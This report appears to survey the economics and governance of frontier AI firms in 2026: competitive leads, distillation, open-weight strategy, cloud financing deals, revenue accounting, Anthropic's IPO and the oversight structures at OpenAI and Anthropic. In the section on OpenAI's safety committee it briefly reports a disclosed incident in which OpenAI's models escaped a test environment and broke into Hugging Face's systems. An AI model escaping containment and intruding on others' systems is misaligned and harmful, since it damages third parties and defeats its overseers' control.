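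*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how customers also learn: a company that builds a product on one model discovers that model's weaknesses and the best ways to instruct it. Some of that knowledge is useless with another model, so the company has a reason to stay even when a competitor's model is slightly better.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI itself might give one firm a permanent lead, though none of these inputs obviously does. If a developer's best internal model helps its researchers work faster, the developer can build the next model sooner, and that one will help even more. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop and think it could eventually leave competitors so far behind that one firm dominates the market.

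A lead could grow if AI speeds up the leader's research more than a follower's. Suppose AI lets the leader do research at 1.5 times the normal speed and a follower at 1.2 times. In a year, the leader gains 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 months of normal progress on the follower, so a four-month lead nearly doubles. If the follower can buy access to the leader's best model, both may work at 1.5 times the normal speed, and the lead stays at four months. The leader's advantage comes from keeping models to itself or having more compute to run them on. Harder research problems could also cancel the effect by slowing the firm that reaches them first.

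Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making this loop the core of its business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it. A prospectus is partly a sales pitch and partly legal protection against disappointed investors, so the warning is weak evidence that the plan will work. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged the gains from AI-assisted research "maybe noticeable but not game-changing". Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October that the institute has since built a test of whether frontier models can automate AI research, and that the answer was "not yet".

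### How rivals catch up

Firms behind the leader do not have to pay to repeat every discovery. They can read published papers, hire people who know how a method works, or learn from a new product that something is possible. Within months of OpenAI releasing its first reasoning model, o1, several developers released their own, some using several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

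Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute. The leaders also learn from smaller firms by reading their papers and hiring their staff. A firm that learned a secret on the day of a release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept advancing.

Distillation helps trailing firms much more than leading ones. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) draws on a review of more than 300 Chinese documents to describe this and similar projects.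 Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models.

Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation can cut the compute needed severalfold, though not tenfold. The evidence is patchy, and savings vary a lot between tests. Smaller models also learn less from distillation. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A model with 32 billion parameters that learned from R1 scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. A developer that wants broad reasoning ability probably still has to pay for its own large-scale training by trial and error.

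Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, data and model design. One of The Business Times' unnamed sources said that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay GLM-5.5. If so, Z.ai had been relying on the technique for its flagship model. But the company kept releasing other models in the meantime, so it evidently did not depend on distillation alone.

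### How far behind the followers are

Most open-weight models come from firms with less compute, so they offer a convenient measure of how far those firms trail the frontier. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its capabilities index. The average gap had been about three months in October 2025.

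Newer measurements cover narrower skills and show longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a furniture-assembly test in September 2026 and six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October. These figures don't prove that the overall gap has grown, because a model can be weaker in one skill than in most others. They do fit a statement in May by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released about ten weeks after his statement, rivalled leading American models on several important benchmarks, but those results didn't refute his claim, which was specifically about cyber capabilities.

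"Four months behind" can also mislead. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes between a backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability, and a forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability. Epoch's four months are backward-looking. At the usual pace of 14 points a year, an 8-point gap equals almost seven months of progress, but the backward-looking gap can be shorter if the leaders were near the follower's level until a recent jump. If the follower lost access to rented chips, the forward-looking gap would lengthen at once, while the backward-looking gap would take months to reflect the loss.

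### Price cuts and switching

A company that can't match the best model can still sell last year's level of performance for much less. David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the cost of a fixed level of performance fell by about 47% a quarter over three years, according to Stewart. At that rate, the cost after a year is about 8% of the original (0.53⁴), a thirteenfold fall. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts the fall at five- to tenfold a year.

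The OECD reports that quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%, or only about fivefold, over about three years. This differs too much from the other measures for noisy data to explain. The measures probably track different things, since a buyer who always moves to the cheapest model that can do the job saves far more than the average customer. All of them suggest strong price pressure, but some of the fall comes from better chips and more efficient software, which would have lowered costs even for a monopolist.

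The best models remain expensive. Gundlach and colleagues stress that much of the progress on hard benchmarks came from models that cost more to run. A developer with a clear lead can charge more, but only until others offer the same ability at a lower price.

Prices might also stop falling so fast, because developers with scarce chips have less reason to undercut each other. *The Epoch Brief* of 1 June 2026 reported an estimate by Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, also of Epoch AI, that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them only three- to fourfold.

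How quickly customers leave depends on how they buy. Developers whose software sends requests through a service such as OpenRouter can often change models with a small edit, whereas people with a single chatbot subscription tend to stay with what they know. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to unpopular models and a strong one from OpenAI. Customers do seem to notice who is ahead, but Anthropic still grew quickly in a quarter that Mowshowitz describes as a struggle.

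### Why a firm would give its model away

A firm that publishes its weights gives up some control over prices and shows its rivals how the model works, but this can still make sense for a company that makes its money elsewhere. Meta sells advertising, so free Llama models didn't undercut its main business. Korinek and Vipra add that Meta came late to language models, and its first Llama was clearly below the frontier. Few people would have paid for it, though many were happy to download it. A later Llama licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission, which kept other giant social networks from benefiting.

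Meta became less open when it had more to protect. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark through its own apps and an API, without downloadable weights, although it planned to offer open versions of its new models eventually. Alibaba has also shown signs of moving towards closed releases. Baidu had committed to closed models, but released an open one after DeepSeek's R1 became popular.

Chinese developers have additional reasons to publish their models. The six leading Chinese firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they have less revenue to lose and more need of attention. Publishing also helps a developer that is short of chips, because customers who download a model run it on their own machines. Alibaba earns money by hosting its open Qwen models for customers who would rather not run them themselves. Xu and colleagues note that by August 2026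 other people had published more than 150,000 modified versions of Qwen, and those people are possible customers for Alibaba's cloud.

Amazon had a similar reason to release an open-weight model, Ergo, in December 2026. It rents out computers on a huge scale, and a popular free model gives people more reason to rent them, even if Amazon earns nothing from the model.

Xu and colleagues model mathematically why a developer's openness might change. A developer sells to a company that builds a product on its AI model, and a competitor arrives in the second period. If the customer learns little that is specific to the first AI model, the developer can't keep the customer cheaply, so it opens up fully and charges a high fee before the competitor arrives. With more such learning, the developer restricts openness to make switching harder. With a great deal of it, the developer lowers its fee and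 restricts openness less, because the customer's experience itself makes switching hard. In this account, a rational firm could reverse its policy without changing its beliefs about openness. The account fits shared tools and documentation better than downloadable weights, since a customer that has the weights can stop paying.

### Natural monopoly or open contest

Under the theory of contestable markets that William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig set out in 1982, even a monopolist has to keep its prices near cost if a rival can enter and leave for free. Frontier AI doesn't meet that condition, because a company that left would lose much of what it had spent. Korinek and Vipra use "contestable" more loosely, to mean that anyone willing to spend enough can compete. Their example is Musk's xAI, whose Grok-2 ranked third within 17 months of the company's founding.

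Staying there was harder, and no Grok model was in the top five in November 2026. Meta's experience also weakens the idea that money buys a place. At the end of 2025 its AI laboratory had nearly as much compute as Anthropic, by Epoch's estimate, but its models were not in the top five either. Anthropic took first place a year later, although it had started with less compute than OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

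A developer apparently needs an enormous amount of compute to compete at the top, but the largest developer does not automatically win. The market looks more like the small, persistent group of firms Sutton describes than a natural monopoly. The lead passes between a few firms that can all afford the next attempt, while customers who don't need the best model buy cheaper ones.

The natural-monopoly view could still prove right if AI begins to do most of the research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would then have reason to keep their strongest models for their own staff, and public rankings would be slow to show that one of them had taken a large lead.

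## Who pays for the computing and what they expect in return

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, and for most of their history their customers did not pay enough to cover the rent. Cloud and chip companies made up much of the difference by investing in the developers, who spent much of the money on the investors' own products.

Suppose a chip company buys $10 billion of new shares in a developer, and the developer spends the money on that company's chips, which cost $4 billion to make. The chip company has its cash back, so it has spent only the $4 billion and now owns $10 billion of shares. It also reports $10 billion of sales and $6 billion of profit, because accountants treat the share purchase as an investment, not as a discount to the customer.

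Critics call such deals circular financing, a name that makes them sound like a trick and obscures the supplier's risk. The supplier effectively takes shares as payment for its chips, so if the developer fails, the shares become worthless and the supplier loses the money it spent making the chips.

### Amazon's money, out and back

Amazon invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 by buying convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Amazon's accounts also show an option to invest up to $5.0 billion more and a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors.

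Anthropic has promised to buy at least $110.0 billion of computing from Amazon and must pay for it even if it goes unused. Sean (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic pays only when Amazon delivers the capacity, so most of the contract is not yet revenue. Amazon has already profited as an investor, booking $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, including $12.3 billion from a higher valuation of its holdings, according to Fortune (2026).

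The $110 billion is almost fourteen times what Amazon paid for the notes, so Amazon can't be funding most of the computing itself. The rest of the money has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

### The other partnerships

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft received about 27% of the for-profit company, and OpenAI committed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. OpenAI has an even larger contract with Oracle, worth about $300 billion, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) from the investors' blog AIStockWire. OpenAI publishes no accounts that could be used to check this figure.

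Google's deal with Anthropic ties funding to growth most directly. The contracts let Google make $30 billion of its funding conditional on revenue targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Anthropic blacked out the targets.

Nvidia announced in September 2025 that it might invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI installed data centres full of Nvidia's chips. Under the plan, most of that money would have returned to Nvidia through spending on its chips, but the companies never completed the deal in that form. Nvidia instead agreed to put $30 billion into a funding round that OpenAI announced in February 2026, alongside up to $50 billion from Amazon. In November 2025, Nvidia had also promised to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

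| Investor and developer | Investment | Developer's commitment to buy computing |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion by January 2025 | $250 billion |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8.0 billion in notes, plus an option on $5.0 billion and a credit facility | At least $110.0 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion by January 2025, plus $30 billion that Google can tie to revenue targets | At least $121.3 billion |
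| Microsoft and Anthropic | Up to $5 billion, announced in November 2025 | At least $44.9 billion |

Anthropic's commercial partners get little formal say in return, and their influence comes from their contracts. They mostly hold non-voting shares, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public.

Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion in rent for leased equipment by accepting notes instead of cash. The notes carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion. Cape Fear Advisors also describe a separate company that borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of that debt. If Anthropic stopped paying,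 Broadcom would lose a large customer and take losses on its loans and guarantees at the same time.

Outsiders have trouble adding up these arrangements. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and counted eighteen relationships, but both sides named each other in only four. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion.

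### Renting from a rival

Google sells chips and cloud computing to Anthropic while its Gemini models compete with Claude. Anthropic also rents a data centre from SpaceXAI, which is more surprising because SpaceXAI has no large stake in Anthropic to protect. Anthropic reportedly pays about $1.25 billion a month through 2029, according to The State of AI, an industry guide. Three years at that rate would total $45 billion, which inter.capital, an investment site, gives as the contract's maximum.

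Either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, so SpaceXAI could take a whole data centre away from a competitor, though it would give up $15 billion a year. Its own models were not among the top five in November, and renting chips to a stronger rival at least covers the cost of the chips.

The big cloud companies also sell to competing AI developers. AIStockWire counts $248 billion of commitments to Amazon from OpenAI and Anthropic together. Subtracting Anthropic's $110 billion leaves about $138 billion from OpenAI. Microsoft also supplies both. A cloud company that sells to both leaders has little reason to care which one wins, as long as the winner keeps buying computing.

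### What the competition authorities found

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began studying Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, using its power to demand internal documents. The staff report, published in January 2025, described more than $20 billion of investment. The FTC pointed out that all three cloud companies also develop their own AI models.

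FTC staff found that the cloud companies had obtained significant equity in the developers, rights to a share of their revenue, and what the FTC called "consultation, control, and exclusivity rights". The developers had to spend large sums on their investors' cloud services, according to a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

Thurrott's *FTC Warns on Big Tech Partnerships with AI Startups* lists information the partners exchanged that ordinary suppliers rarely see: development methods, joint chip designs, finances and customer usage. A cloud company could use such data to decide what its own AI team should build next. FTC staff also worried that other developers would find it harder to get computing and engineers, and that the developers in these partnerships would find it expensive to change clouds.

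The report described possible harms and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Two of the five commissioners partly dissented, and their statement, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), stressed AI's promise for innovation and growth. Ferguson became the agency's chair three days later.

European authorities mostly decided that the partnerships fell outside their merger rules. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in 2024 that it could not review Amazon's investment in Anthropic, partly because Anthropic's UK sales were too small. It cleared Google's investment in Anthropic that year because it found that Google had not gained material influence over the company. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained control. The European Commission had concluded in 2024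 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI.

These decisions did not establish that the partnerships were good for competition. The test in merger law is whether one company has gained a certain degree of power over another, and a long purchase contract can bind a developer without giving anyone that power. Exclusivity has since become less of a concern, because OpenAI and Anthropic each buy from several clouds. But Amazon and Microsoft now deal closely with both developers, which may have increased the concern about information.

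### How $70 billion became $50 billion

In September 2026 several news outlets reported that OpenAI's run-rate revenue was close to $70 billion, but in October the figure turned out to be about $50 billion. The two figures differ because they treat sales through cloud partners differently, as Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, and not because OpenAI lost customers.

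Suppose a customer pays $100 to use a model through a cloud company. The cloud company keeps $40, and the developer has other costs of $50.

| | Gross counting | Net counting |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $60 |
| Cloud company's cut, as a cost | $40 | – |
| Other costs | $50 | $50 |
| Profit | $10 | $10 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 10% | 17% |

Anthropic counts the full $100, while OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with US accounting rules, and the right choice depends on details such as who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies. If the restatement was accurate, cloud partners were keeping about $20 billion a year from sales of OpenAI's models.

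The difference affects any comparison of the two firms' revenue. Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter. OpenAI had about $10 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Multiplying OpenAI's figure by 70/50 gives roughly $14 billion, so Anthropic was probably still ahead, but by about $3 billion rather than $7 billion. Epoch AI's total of $105 billion for the two firms in August also appears to mix the methods.

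### Losses on paper and bills in cash

Most of Anthropic's recent losses are accounting charges rather than cash spent. According to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), the company lost $42 billion in 2025, of which $34 billion was an accounting charge. It lost another $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, mostly because of convertible notes like Amazon's. If an investor lends $1 billion that will turn into shares, and the shares then rise tenfold, the company owes shares worth $10 billion and must record a $9 billion loss, even though no cash leaves the company. Amazon's large gain and part of Anthropic's loss came from the same rise in Anthropic's value.

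Operating results exclude those revaluations. The table uses quarterly figures from the amended prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| Anthropic, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
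| Operating profit or loss | –$1.7 billion | $1.0 billion | –$0.6 billion |

In October, Mowshowitz called Anthropic profitable, citing its positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Its third-quarter loss became public a few days later, but this only partly undermines his claim, because the loss included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion.

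OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its adjusted operating loss for the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, according to The Next Web. Its run-rate revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, and quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). OpenAI expected to use up about $278 billion of cash between 2026 and 2030, according to a Financial Times report cited in Blake's *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (2026).

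Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to spend far more than they earn. In November, Anthropic reported about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, which equals about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. AIStockWire estimates OpenAI's commitments at $730.4 billion, or nearly fifteen years of revenue. That is probably an undercount, because AIStockWire used the same method for Anthropic and got only $671.5 billion.

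These totals are less alarming than they look. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) puts the commitments that Anthropic can end, or owes only under certain conditions, at $213.8 billion. Some payments run until 2045, and the full $895.4 billion spread evenly until then would come to about $47 billion a year, well below the $68 billion a year that Anthropic was earning. But the payments are unlikely to be even, because chips wear out or become obsolete long before 2045.

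### Why fixed bills push a developer to grow

Suppose a developer expects revenue of $100 million, has committed to spend $60 million on computing, and has $30 million of other costs. It expects a profit of $10 million. If revenue is 20% lower than expected, it loses $10 million. If its computing bill also fell 20%, to $48 million, it would still make $2 million.

The developer can't cut the $60 million, so it has to sell more or find new investors. A stronger model helps with both. If the developer delays that model, it still pays for the computing, although it can use the chips for research or to run older models. None of the contracts known from the filings requires a release by a particular date, so the pressure on release dates is inferred from the sums involved. Google's revenue targets are more concrete, because Anthropic could lose access to funding if it misses them.

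Developers could avoid the risk of idle chips by signing fewer long contracts, but short-term computing is also expensive. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on it in the third quarter and told investors that it cost "significantly more" than computing under multi-year contracts. If the SpaceXAI deal counts as short-term, its $3.75 billion a quarter may account for most of that spending.

Anthropic's early bet on growth has worked so far because its revenue grew faster than the bills it had agreed to in advance, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. If growth stopped, the company would still owe those bills without the added revenue it was counting on to pay them.

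Google and Meta pay for their AI laboratories mainly out of advertising profits. Google DeepMind doesn't need to keep winning over new investors, and it could still pay for electricity after releasing a disappointing model. But its researchers must compete for chips with Google's other businesses, including the cloud business that serves Anthropic. A better chatbot could also damage Google's search business, which is old and very profitable. A parent company can tolerate years of losses in AI if it believes that falling behind would cost it more.

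Even these parent companies have begun to seek outside funding. By June 2026 Google had announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Their shareholders can also object to the spending and compare it with what the same money would have earned in advertising.

### Selling shares to the public

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus in June 2026 and published the full version on 26 October. In November it sold shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). The company itself sold 956 million shares, according to its announcement (Anthropic, 2026), so it raised about $79 billion before fees. Mowshowitz says it already had $131 billion on hand. The two sums together would equal a little under a quarter of its commitments.

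US law requires a company to warn investors of what could go wrong, and Anthropic's list of risks ran to 93 pages (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). It included the company's dispute with the Pentagon, Dario Amodei's reputation, and "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The November amendment to the filing added that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own definition of AI dramatically speeding up progress, which would trigger extra safety rules.

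Once a company is listed, a slow quarter becomes public and can lower its share price within hours. A lower price reduces the value of employees' shares and makes it more expensive for the company to raise more money. Listing also helps outsiders judge the firm. They know about Anthropic's minimum payments and Google's revenue targets only because the company had to file them.

Sam Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment" because of the work needed on safety, as Ma (2026) reports in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. His safety reason may well be sincere, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, since a prospectus would have shown investors that it was losing more than a dollar for every dollar it earned.

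### Is the money only going in circles?

Circular financing has ended badly before. In the late 1990s, telecoms equipment makers such as Lucent lent money to young phone companies, which used it to buy their equipment. The sales were real, but many of the customers failed and could not repay the loans. People who fear a repeat in AI argue that investors' money makes demand look larger than it is. They also worry that if Anthropic or OpenAI ran short of cash, its suppliers would lose future sales and the value of their shares in it at the same time, leaving them less money to invest in other companies.

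How serious this is depends on how much money enters from outside the loop. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's revenue covered about half of its computing bill, by Zinner's figures. A year later, the bill was 55% of revenue. Some of Anthropic's customers are start-ups that also depend on investors' money, but it also has about 250 customers that each brought it more than $10 million in revenue over twelve months.

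Epoch AI's revenue estimates support the view that money does not yet limit the leading developers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue has been growing faster than their spending on computing. Epoch AI describes a feedback loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which produces better AI. In the third quarter, Anthropic paid extra for chips at short notice while it had more than $100 billion in the bank, so it was evidently short of chips rather than money.

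Epoch also acknowledges that 2026 could be the last year of very rapid growth, because coding tools are driving that growth and most of their likely buyers will soon have them. OpenAI's flat revenue in October and November is an early hint of a slowdown, though two months is a short time. A funding shortage would probably affect OpenAI first. Its revenue covered just under half of its adjusted operating costs in the third quarter, so it still depends on investors, several of whom are also its suppliers.

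## Who runs the firms and who can overrule them

Investors and suppliers can put pressure on a developer, but its leaders decide how much testing a model gets and when it goes on sale. Whether anyone can overrule them depends on who appoints the board, who holds the votes, and whether the staff would accept the decision. OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days after most employees threatened to quit.

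| Leader | Training | Earlier work | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Left Stanford, where he studied computer science | Founded Loopt, a location-sharing app; ran Y Combinator, which funds start-ups | Chief executive of OpenAI |
| Greg Brockman | Left Harvard, then MIT | Chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe | President of OpenAI |
| Dario Amodei | Physics at Stanford; doctorate in biophysics at Princeton | Research at Baidu, Google and OpenAI | Chief executive of Anthropic |
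| Daniela Amodei | English literature at UC Santa Cruz | Politics, Stripe, then safety and policy at OpenAI | President of Anthropic |
| Demis Hassabis | Computer science at Cambridge; doctorate in neuroscience at UCL | Designed video games; co-founded DeepMind | Chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet |
| Koray Kavukcuoglu | Aerospace engineering in Ankara; doctorate in computer science at New York University | Research at DeepMind | Senior vice president running Google DeepMind |
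| Elon Musk | Physics and economics at Pennsylvania | PayPal, SpaceX and Tesla; co-founded OpenAI | Head of SpaceX and SpaceXAI |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Left Harvard | Founded Facebook | Chair and chief executive of Meta |
| Alexandr Wang | Left MIT | Co-founded Scale AI, which supplies labelled training data | Joined Meta in 2025 as chief AI officer |
| Liang Wenfeng | Engineering at Zhejiang University | Co-founded the hedge fund High-Flyer | Founder and chief executive of DeepSeek |
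| Yang Zhilin | Computer science at Tsinghua; doctorate at Carnegie Mellon | Language-model research; co-founded Recurrent AI | Founder and chief executive of Moonshot |

Four of the eleven left university early to work on start-ups, and four have doctorates in computer science or neuroscience. Liang came from finance. His fund used machine learning to trade shares and had bought thousands of Nvidia chips before he started DeepSeek.

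### New roles in 2026

Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive in August 2026, after a bad few months for Google. Its next large model was well behind its June target (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Gemini, had left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis, had gone to Anthropic. Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations but not the title, and he reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet. He had spent 13 years at DeepMind, where he set up the deep-learning team (Hürriyet Daily News, *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*).

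At OpenAI, Brockman gained power without a new title. He took over the ChatGPT business in July when Fidji Simo left, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026). A month later he told the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, that her time at the company was ending, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*. A person familiar with his plans told Axios that he wanted a team that could overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses (*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026).

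Brockman lost most of his management duties in 2019, when Altman became chief executive. *Керівники OpenAI звільняються з компанії* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch reporting, describes his return. The infrastructure and product teams now report to him. The head of one product group joked that everyone ultimately reports to him.

### Former colleagues and their reasons for leaving

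OpenAI announced in 2018 that Musk was leaving its board to avoid a conflict with Tesla's work on AI. Emails OpenAI published in 2024 suggested a struggle over control. The founders had agreed that they needed a for-profit company to raise enough money, and Musk wanted to run it or attach OpenAI to Tesla. Musk says the others turned a charity he had paid for into a business. When he started xAI in 2023, he said he wanted an AI that sought the truth and wasn't trained to be politically correct.

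The Amodeis left OpenAI at the end of 2020 with several colleagues. Dario Amodei has denied the common assumption that they left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He said that the group had its own view of how to develop powerful AI carefully and that arguing with someone else's vision was a waste of effort. OpenAI's friendly announcement of the departures predicted that their new project would probably do less product development and more research. The prediction about products was wrong, since Anthropic probably earned more than OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026.

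DeepMind's founders stayed with Google but spent years asking for a legally separate structure, and the talks ended in 2021 without one. In China, investors in Yang's previous company, Recurrent AI, began arbitration against him in 2024, alleging that he had started Moonshot without their consent.

These explanations come from people with companies to promote, and citing a disagreement about safety attracts staff better than citing a wish to be in charge. They could have had both motives. The rivalry has also continued in court, where a judge in June 2026 dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI had induced an engineer to steal its trade secrets, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

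### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

Since October 2025, OpenAI has consisted of a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, and the public benefit corporation it controls, OpenAI Group, which builds and sells the models. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company's board can dismiss Altman. If it refused to, the Foundation could replace the directors with people who would.

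Control of OpenAI doesn't depend on owning most of its shares. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Later funding rounds will have changed those percentages. Altman received no shares in the restructuring. Any that Brockman held at the time would be part of the 47%.

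Shareholders have some power over OpenAI's board too. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, found in the corporate filings that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove directors, although shareholders other than the Foundation can't use this to remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months (*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025). Delaware's attorney general, however, described the Foundation's power to remove directors as exclusive, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

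Such a vote would be hard to win. If votes followed the original shareholdings, shareholders other than the Foundation would have 74%, and the holders of about nine-tenths of those votes would have to agree. Without Microsoft, the others would have only 47%, which would not be enough. Still, a director who often put the mission ahead of profit would know that investors could remove them.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or block a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests and consider only the mission of making AI benefit humanity, but they may weigh profit on other questions. OpenAI has not published its definition of "safety and security", so a decision to train a larger model sooner could arguably count as either kind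 of question.

Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said its requests for more data had held up other models, and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this encouraging, but the public doesn't know which models he meant or how long the delays lasted.

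The same update describes a committee of part-time board members with no known staff of their own. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation, but not whether the committee knew about earlier warning signs and so had a chance to act on them.

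The two boards also have nearly the same members. As of September, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Two new directors ran businesses that were prominent OpenAI customers. The agreement with California required a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board within a year. The Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. He joins the safety committee and can attend the company's board meetings without voting.

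The Foundation also has a financial interest in growth. It holds a warrant that gives it more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Its original 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies a company value of $500 billion. If the number of shares stayed the same, the warrant would start to pay at a value of around $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain warns that this could make the safety committee favour speed. The $130 billion stake probably creates a stronger incentive to do the same.

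Outside the company, the attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise the arrangement. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it gives up its right to appoint directors, and the attorney general can go to court if OpenAI breaks the agreement. That gives a state official real power over OpenAI, but a court case would be a slow way to stop an imminent release.

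### Anthropic's trust and its founders' special share

Anthropic gave the power to choose directors to a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five members have no financial stake in the company. Under the terms in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the Trust would at first elect one of five directors, then two, and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The Trust now elects most of the board, and those directors have enough votes that they could dismiss Dario Amodei.

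Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus describes a single special share that gives the seven co-founders together 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If the founders vote together, they can decide an ordinary shareholder vote however many shares the public buys, but the special share doesn't let them choose most of the directors.

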